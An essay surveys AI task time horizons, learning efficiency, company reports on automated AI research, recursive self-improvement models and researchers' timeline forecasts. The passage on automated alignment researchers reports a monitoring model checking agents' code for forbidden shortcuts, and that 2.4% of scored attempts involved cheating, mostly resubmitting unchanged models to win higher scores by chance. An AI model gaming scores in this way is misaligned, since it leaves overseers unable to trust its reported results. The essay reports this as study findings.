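Some tasks are easy for a developer to score during training but hard for the agent to check while it works. Redwood Research's impression is that models do much worse on these tasks than on ones they can check themselves, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that nobody can easily score. If models succeeded mainly because they had practised on scored tasks, they should do well whenever the developer can score the work. Feedback during the task therefore seems to matter more than feedback in training, though the evidence is one researcher's judgement rather than a measurement.

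MirrorCode supports the general finding but shows its limits. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The original programs are public, so models may have memorised parts of them. Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because models recreated several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to recreate some they had memorised.

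AI looks less impressive in ordinary work. METR (2025) suggested that scores on automatically graded tasks might exaggerate how useful AI is in practice. That would help explain why AI tools slowed developers down in METR's own trial, which included many hour-long tasks, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses newer company data to argue that the gap between scores and practical usefulness is widening. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

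### Projects that divide into pieces

A large project may also be a shorter task than it looks. In the forum discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one commenter proposed measuring a project's length by imagining an unlimited supply of workers, each of whom can work on it for only T hours before someone new takes over. The length is the smallest T that would still get the project done.

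For recreating a program, the commenter thought T might be a few days or a week, even if one person would need a year. Each newcomer could pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, and change the code without breaking the other tests. A search for security flaws can be split up similarly, since different people can look in different places. The commenter expected a team like this to make many mistakes that the tests didn't cover and to write hard-to-maintain code, and the AI-written programs seemed to have the same faults.

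The essay's author largely agreed and accepted that the horizon on this measure might be only a few days, but pointed out that a shorter horizon would then be enough to have a large effect. An AI that could match a team of people who each stayed for a week might speed up AI research a lot, provided the work divided well. AI agents may also suit this arrangement better than people, because they can quickly take in a complicated project if someone has written down its current state.

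In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra explains why longer work tends to be easier to divide. Finding a single bug is hard to split among several people because each step depends on the result of the last. A month-long project can usually be split into parts, such as the checkout page and the stock system of an online shop. If this held for all long work, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size.

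Planned Obsolescence doubts that long projects can be fully split into short tasks, because someone who understands the whole project has to divide it. Splitting a six-month project precisely enough for people who know nothing else about it might take two months. Cotra suggests that a mathematician who spends a year on one hard conjecture may be doing a single year-long task.

The pattern of failures also suggests that more checking and repair doesn't help with some parts of a project. If fatal mistakes happened at a constant rate, as in the simple model above, the 50% horizon would be about 6.6 times the 90% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9). An agent with a 50% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) would then have a 90% horizon of about 300 hours. Redwood Research instead predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon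 would be only hours or days.

Another commenter inferred that some of these projects contain a "trap", a step that needs an idea or good judgement and that the agent can't get past by trying again. The essay's author agreed that some tasks contain a part that AI systems find hard. So an agent may complete a year-long project and fail at a two-day task because only the second contains such a step.

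### How much one long attempt can teach

Even if a developer could run millions of long attempts, the model might learn little from each. Sutskever worried that a model working on a long task might get no feedback until the end. Information theory gives a way to measure how little information that final result can convey.

If a model succeeds with probability p, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides on average

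H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. The table compares four ways of using a million tokens, assuming that each token of ordinary text conveys one bit that the model couldn't predict.

| How the model uses a million tokens | Information from the feedback |
|---|---|
| Predicts a million tokens of text | 1,000,000 bits |
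| Attempts 1,000 short tasks and solves half | Up to 1,000 bits |
| Attempts one long task with a 50% chance of success | 1 bit |
| Attempts one long task with a 1% chance of success | 0.08 bits |

By this measure, a long attempt provides a thousandth as much information as short tasks that use the same number of tokens. A long attempt provides even less if the model nearly always fails. Even Kokotajlo's 100 million long tasks would provide at most 100 million bits from their final results, about a sixtieth of the information in the human genome.

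Whether that is too little depends on what the model still has to learn. Picking the best of 1,000 strategies that a model already knows takes only about ten bits. If short training has taught it to plan, write code and test its work, a modest number of long attempts could teach it when to do each. A skill that the model lacks entirely would take many more bits. The argument is therefore much stronger against learning new skills from final results than against completing long tasks with skills the model already has. Bits also differ in value, since most of those in ordinary text concern details of wording that matter little for the task.

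Developers can also provide more feedback on each attempt. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and a model can learn from the result of each test. Together, the results can provide far more information than a single pass or fail for the whole program, though less than 2,001 bits, because one bug can make many tests fail.

A model can learn still more by working out why an attempt failed. Suppose it spends two days training a small network and gets a bad result. A pass-or-fail verdict gives at most one bit of information, but the log can contain far more. It may show that the errors began when the program loaded the same file twice. The developer could then give the model short exercises on that mistake. The extra information is useful only if the model or a person finds the right explanation.

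These remedies work best where results are easy to check. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that feedback on research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, takes extremely long to arrive, because even peer reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will prove. In a small example from METR's November update, reported by Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Reinforcement learning would need many scored designs to improve this ability, and an expert would have to spend time scoring each one.

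### Completing a task and learning from it

A person who spends a month on a project learns things that make their next month more productive, but an agent can finish the same project without improving in this way. If a hundred copies of the agent each repair a few failing tests and leave notes for the next, the program may work at the end even though no copy understood more than its own part.

METR's measure doesn't separate these outcomes, because it records only whether the agent succeeds. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* describes a one-month horizon as roughly a new employee's first project, or the work of a researcher who has just changed teams. An agent with a one-month horizon might therefore match a newcomer's first month but not their sixth. The commenter who proposed the decomposed measure similarly concluded that if agents succeed mainly by dividing up work, they will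 probably be weaker at learning on the job, do best on problems close to their training, and need close human involvement for longer.

*Continual Learning Bench* compares models with and without memory, and researchers could do the same with projects of this size. For example, Opus 4.7 could recreate a second bioinformatics program with and without its record of recreating gotree. If the record saved no time and prevented no mistakes, Opus 4.7 would have learned nothing useful for the next job from work that would take a person weeks.

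This difference also affects what kind of long training a developer would need. Kokotajlo's mixture could teach a model to finish long projects even if those projects divided neatly into pieces. To teach it to learn over weeks, the developer would have to choose tasks in which early experience makes later work easier, and reward the model for using that experience. Replacing the worker every few days would not work, because the same worker has to gain the experience and do the later work. Small problems along the way could still provide earlier feedback.

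## What the automation of AI research shows so far

An agent that finishes long projects without learning much from them could still speed up AI research, as Cotra came to expect. AI companies now use agents in their own research every day, which provides early evidence on whether she was right. Most of the figures come from companies that sell the models being measured, and outsiders cannot check those figures.

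### What the companies report

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Engineers still direct and review the work, so the figure doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar changes among its own research staff. The table gives some of the two companies' other measures.

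| Measure | Result | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day (Anthropic) | 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | It counts lines, whatever their value |
| Employees' estimates of their output with Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Median of 4 times what they would produce without AI | People tend to overestimate this gain |
| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions (Anthropic) | 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier | A Claude model judges the sessions |
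| Working time of agents (OpenAI) | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | An agent can run for hours without producing anything useful |
| Experiments per researcher (OpenAI) | In August 2026, the most since tracking began in January 2025 | OpenAI also had much more computation |

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It defines such an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to choose the question or learn the job. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

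Even on well-defined tasks, the agents often needed help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI does not say why, and the figure counts all interventions alike. A researcher may give an agent information it had no access to, such as where a dataset is stored, make up for its failure to learn by repeating yesterday's correction, or make up for its unreliability by stopping it from deleting a file.

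More direct evidence about learning comes from OpenAI staff, who say that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Knowledge of these systems is specific to one workplace, and Patel expected models to lack that kind of knowledge. The agents may have learned it from documents and code in their context, or OpenAI may have trained its models on it.

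### Research with a score

Agents do best when someone has already decided how to measure success. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a small training program without changing what the program computes. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result does not mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast.

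Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, but they worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models.

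A later study shows in more detail how this kind of research works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that make small language models behave better. They chose ten failures with existing benchmarks, such as deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours, and each repeated the same steps:

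1. The agent reads a survey of the literature, the other agents' results and its own notes on earlier attempts.
2. It chooses a method and writes a short paper on it before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result for the others.

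Every round began with a fresh session, so an agent could learn from earlier rounds only through what it and the other agents had written down. In a test on one failure, hiding the other agents' results lowered the final score from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. This suggests that shared notes helped, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the small model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team picked for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

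Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for fixing one of these failures, covering seven failures in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents typically took about six hours to find a method that did. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents scored about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. If all 150 had been equally good, the highest score would still have exceeded their true quality by about 2.6 times the typical measurement error. On three of the seven failures, the human ideas were also easy to beat, because none improved behaviour on every benchmark without harming the model's general abilities.

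Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest between people and agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150. The results show that many cheap attempts can replace a few well-chosen ones, which is close to the brute-force search that Cotra described in 2022. We can infer little from them about whether an agent learns as much from one experiment as a person does.

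The same approach can help train a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested over 50 solutions. The best solution raised the early version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet could prepare data but not invent training methods, and people had chosen the failures and the audit.

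### Research without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody gave it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how developers can control them. The second was how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that its data no longer resembles its training data.

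For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting chips and full web access to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who had worked on each question for months graded the papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People had to fix only one bug, which was in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

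The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and similar to those the human authors had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results and settled for something less interesting. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work, a conclusion that one grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

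Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. Sol found a better dataset but otherwise failed in much the same way.

Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the leading researchers had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. They disclosed this and released most of their records so that others can judge the work. They could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest public model, because Anthropic limits what that model can do in AI research.

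### Why the agents failed

The records of these two projects help to separate four possible causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence that it mattered | What weakens that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Repeated criticism did not change an agent's basic approach | Nobody gave an agent a second project to see whether it had improved |
| Poor judgement | Agents drew broad conclusions from a few weak tests | It may itself result from not having learned from past projects |
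| Unreliability | Agents forgot page limits and rules about exploration | Following these rules would not have made the findings important |
| Lack of access | The human authors had months and used far more computation | Both Opus agents left over half of their model budget unused |

Poor judgement explains the rejections best. The graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, which more computation would not have fixed. Lack of access to computation may have mattered more in Sol's run. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for larger experiments, although it could have planned its spending better.

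The agents' response to criticism is harder to interpret. One agent could ask a separate copy of the model to review its drafts, and the reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised, and the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues saw that GPT-5.1 could list the rules in a CL-bench document but did not reliably follow them. The agent had the criticism in its context, but it may have failed to learn from it, or it may have understood it and had no better idea. The collaborators disagreed about whether to call this a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into one view.

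Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment that offers clearer evidence of slow learning. Researchers at Epoch AI had frontier models, including Opus 4.8, play a complex board game 30 times and keep notes on what they learned, but the models did not improve. This doesn't settle what went wrong in the research projects, though, because the agents there did not get a series of similar attempts.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the person had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Any sensible suggestion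 has a good chance of beating a known mistake, so the 64% does not mean that Mythos has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful, because both models were tested on the same moments.

### Finding something new without learning quickly

A system can discover something nobody knew and still learn very inefficiently. AlphaEvolve (2025), which Kirgis and colleagues list among earlier experiments, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the successful ones. Its developers reported improvements on problems in mathematics and computing. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 succeeds and each costs ten cents. The discovery then costs about $1,000, and it is worth just as much as if a person had found it on the first attempt.

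Such results count against the view that models can only repeat what people have written. They are weaker evidence against Benson-Tilsen's doubts about new concepts, because a better algorithm may combine only familiar techniques.

The automated safety researchers mostly used familiar approaches. When they worked on the small model's tendency to agree with the user, 98% of their methods trained it on its own better answers, an approach that built on earlier work. This fits an objection from a reader of Cotra's 2022 revision that brute-force search would find only the easier improvements.

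But Chen and colleagues got more novel methods from the agents by accepting only those that another model rated as sufficiently novel. On two failures, this raised the novelty of the best method from 39 to 64 and from 42 to 66 on a 100-point scale, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate audit, one did much better than the agents' usual methods and the other did worse. So the agents make some of their conventional choices by default, not because they can't propose anything else, though a model's rating of novelty is a rough measure.

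Search of this kind requires a quick and trustworthy check. A computer can verify many mathematical results, but no program can reliably tell whether a research question is worth asking. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such hard-to-check tasks can look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. More attempts would not fix this, and might produce more convincing mistakes. Even in the study by Chen and colleagues, where attempts were scored, 2.4% involved cheating. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

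### Whether the gains feed on themselves

AI could make researchers more productive without setting off an acceleration that sustains itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when better AI would keep speeding up AI progress even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their simplest model, this happens when

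r = a × b × c

is greater than 1. The three factors follow the loop from research to better algorithms, from better algorithms to better AI, and from better AI back to research:

- a is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient, in the long run, for each 1% increase in research effort.
- b is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable.
- c is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

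They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so a is 1. They put c at about 6.5, which means doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires b to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research for each point. They estimate that b is about 9%, based on engineers' reported gains since coding agents appeared, so r is about 0.6.

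A value below 1 still allows AI to speed up research. If more human researchers made algorithms 1% more efficient, the better AI would add about another 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. But the effect would fade without new researchers or chips.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, counting every stage of training, algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year. They also note that agents have recently added to research effort, so it may have grown faster than they assume. The table shows how these possibilities change the threshold.

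| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Extra research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 32% |

An estimate of 9% would already be enough with the second row's figures but far too low with the third row's. The 9% is also doubtful, because engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering does not produce an equal increase in research. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

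The threshold could also move as AI improves some parts of research more than others. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computation to almost nothing, the total would fall only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. An efficient learner might well require a new architecture.

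AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming as good at other work. In that case, r could exceed 1 while most of the economy changed slowly. A model could keep reducing the cost of training and still fail to learn a video editor's job if the editor's experience never entered its data.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson et al., 2026) shows that automating research can overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas in two ways. Advances in one field can help others, and higher economic output can pay for more research. AI companies already spend revenue and investors' money on chips and data, so progress could accelerate even if better algorithms alone were not enough. But this takes longer than improving algorithms, because companies have to earn or raise the money and then build the data centres.

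## How the answer changes forecasts

Whether forecasters think AI must learn efficiently before it can be transformative affects how much training they think a model needs, or how soon they expect AI to take over some kind of work. Few give a probability that efficient learning is required. Forecasters also predict different events, so a date for automating AI research is not directly comparable with one for automating most jobs.

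### Cotra's forecasts of 2020 and 2022

In 2020 Cotra forecast the arrival of AI that would make economic growth ten times faster. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, and she moved her dates earlier.

| Chance of transformative AI | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | – | 2036 |
| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |
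| 60% | About 2064 | About 2050 |

Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which triples the odds. She did not say how many years each of her reasons contributed. In 2022 she listed them roughly in order of importance, with the lower bar first and her doubts about the need for meta-learning second. A year later, in *AI Timelines*, she called her change of mind about meta-learning the biggest adjustment. The two reasons are connected, so their effects are hard to separate.

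A rough calculation suggests that shorter training horizons mattered a lot to Cotra's forecast. By the figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her forecast had effective compute growing by a factor of 3.6 a year. At that rate, it takes about eight years to grow 30,000-fold. Shortening a model's training horizon from 8.8 hours to one second reduces the compute needed to train it by roughly the same factor. Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, but correcting this moves the forecast less than two years earlier. Eight years overstates the effect of shorter horizons on her median, because she already gave them some weight in 2020 and did not rule out longer ones in 2022.

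Her 2022 forecast adds almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but only one point a year in the following decade. When readers questioned this drop, she replied that developers were increasing their spending on training very quickly from a low base and could not do so indefinitely. Patel also argued in June 2025 that training compute could not keep growing more than fourfold a year beyond this decade. If they are right, a missing ability that holds AI back for three years could delay transformative AI by much longer, because the rapid growth in training compute might end in the meantime.

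### What would have changed minds in 2023

In the November 2023 debate, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063. Medians can exaggerate a disagreement, though. Cotra gave a 25% chance to Kokotajlo's median scenario or something faster, compared with his 50%.

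Erdil gave a 50% chance that a compute-based model like Cotra's captured most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly agree with her forecast. Otherwise, he saw no clear path to transformative AI and expected it to take much longer. He put a one-in-three chance on it taking more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance on more than 175.

Evidence of better learning would have brought the forecasts closer together. Erdil said he would probably shorten his timelines substantially if, in 2025, he saw an AI trained on other kinds of video game become decent at its first shooting game within an hour. According to the closing summary, which all three approved, extreme transfer would also move Cotra towards Kokotajlo's timelines. The opening summary includes Kokotajlo among those whose timelines would shorten, but the closing one notes that he did not consider transfer a crux.

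Kokotajlo then sketched a fast scenario, and each of them gave a probability of AGI by 2027 after every stage.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: it becomes a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model plays some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
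| Mid-2025: a newer model keeps gaining skills from its customers' tasks | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: its successor does nearly all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026: superintelligence arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mid-2025 stage comes closest to continual learning. At that stage, Kokotajlo's odds rose by a factor of about four, Cotra's by three and Erdil's by two and a half. But the model also doubles researchers' productivity at this stage, so continual learning cannot account for the whole change. The video games changed Erdil's odds by only three points, perhaps because it was unclear from the scenario how much they differed from the games in training.

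Erdil raised his probability from 30% to 95% at the next stage because he thought an AI that did basically all the work of running an AI lab would already be AGI. He said he might raise his probability slightly or not at all if the AI automated only the research.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of transformative AI by some date is 10% if it requires efficient learning and 50% if it doesn't. Someone whose credence in the requirement is q should then give it a probability of

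0.10q + 0.50(1 − q).

A 30% credence in the requirement gives a 38% chance of transformative AI by the date, and a 70% credence gives 22%. If the date passes without transformative AI, someone who started at 30% should raise their credence in the requirement to about 44%, because the delay is more likely if the requirement is real.

The requirement matters much less if efficient learning is likely to arrive soon anyway, so the last column below uses 40% instead of 10%.

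| Credence in the requirement | Efficient learning unlikely by the date | Efficient learning likely by the date |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 47% |
| 70% | 22% | 43% |

Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI needs efficient learning and still make nearly the same forecast. People who agree that it matters can also disagree about when it will come. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would have continual learning by the end of 2028.

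### Recent forecasts

Many forecasters revised their views in November 2026, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own work on research probably caused most of the acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

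| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Cotra | March 2026 | AI does all AI research without people | 10% by the end of 2026 |
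| Greenblatt | August 2025 | AI can fully automate AI research | 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by the start of 2033 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

The figures for Kokotajlo and Erdil come from Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil had already cut his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30 in early 2025. AI's mathematical ability and revenue had grown faster than he expected, but models' ability to stay coherent over long contexts had improved only at about the trend rate. In 2023 he had expected in-context learning to improve gradually along with hardware and other algorithms, so he treated weak learning as a source of delay. He now expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, during 2027. Such an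 AI would resemble the demonstration he said would change his mind, but his forecast does not specify how quickly it must learn each game.

Kokotajlo treats continual learning as a breakthrough that automated research will bring. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast an earlier milestone, the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

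The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, explains a simple way to estimate this date from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If uplift is now u, and u − 1 doubles every d months, uplift will reach the level U of an automated coder after

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which give about 21 months, or spring 2028. With u = 1.04, roughly his lower bound for present uplift, the same formula gives 2030.

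Learning efficiency is not among these inputs. The full model can also extrapolate from revenue or from METR's time horizons, but neither measures learning efficiency separately. If engineers lose time because AI cannot learn on the job, current uplift already reflects that loss. The extrapolation could still fail if the remaining work depends more on learning. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, has a similar worry that AI systems' alignment and judgement might improve more slowly than their technical skill, which would slow the growth of uplift. His colleague Eli Lifland thinks modelling data shortages separately would lengthen the forecast a bit.

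The project's August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, without governments slowing it down. Naam and Mowshowitz think progress will be slower than the project expects. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives less than a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and says he differs from the project on this. That implies the project's latest figure is at least 50%.

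Cotra no longer treats efficient learning as a requirement, though in 2023 she expected weak learning to cause delays. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. By March, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative". She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

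Cotra kept her 10% chance of fully automated AI research in 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She names research judgement and creativity as the main gaps. Her post does not discuss how efficiently models learn, but either ability might depend on learning from experience. She also suggests that teams of agents might manage without any one agent developing a long-term understanding of a project, because they can keep far more detailed records than people do.

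Patel thinks AI needs to learn on the job to automate most white-collar work, but could do some long tasks without it. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, a project he expected to take a competent manager a week. His June 2025 forecasts are probably out of date, since Mowshowitz lists him among those who shortened their timelines in November 2026.

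Anthropic's forecast does not require continual learning. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that powerful AI, as Anthropic defines it, would surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work independently for weeks and run as millions of copies. The definition does not require it to get better at a particular job over several months. This fits Amodei's later view that broad knowledge and in-context learning may be enough.

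Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood essay, gave Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance. His own forecast in the table comes from Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Like Amodei, he does not treat human-level learning as a requirement, so the two differ mainly over how fast other abilities will improve. The November findings are evidence of faster progress than Greenblatt expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

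### The pace after automation begins

Two forecasters who agree on when AI will automate its own development may still disagree about how quickly it will then transform other work. Greenblatt's essay includes a month-by-month schedule that would fit Anthropic's prediction. In it, AI automates research engineering in December 2026 and all AI research in February 2027, then meets Anthropic's definition of powerful AI in March. In that last step, automated researchers rapidly reduce how much data AI needs to become good at work in other fields. Greenblatt thinks the whole schedule is unlikely, but it shows how efficient learning could come after automation begins and lead to much faster progress in the following months.

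Cotra described a slower version in 2023. She compared the first AI engineers to grizzly bears, which have an instinct for catching salmon. Training would give these AIs good instincts for coding, but they would not learn an unrelated skill as readily as a person. She expected this to leave many awkward gaps, but thought AIs that transfer their learning as well as people do would follow only a few years later.

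If automated researchers can't invent an efficient learner, those few years could become many. That possibility may explain why automating research alone would have changed Erdil's forecast so little.

If models could learn new methods efficiently while in use, labs could also avoid some of the time they spend retraining them. In August the AI Futures Project began to account for the need to train a new model before a lab benefits from many software improvements. This slowed the acceleration that the project predicted after automated coding. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, to allow for bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

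Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects research automation to make capabilities improve much faster within a year or two. He warns in his lectures that this could soon produce billions of agents better than the best people at almost everything (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Patel thinks change could be similarly abrupt without automated research, once models can learn on the job.
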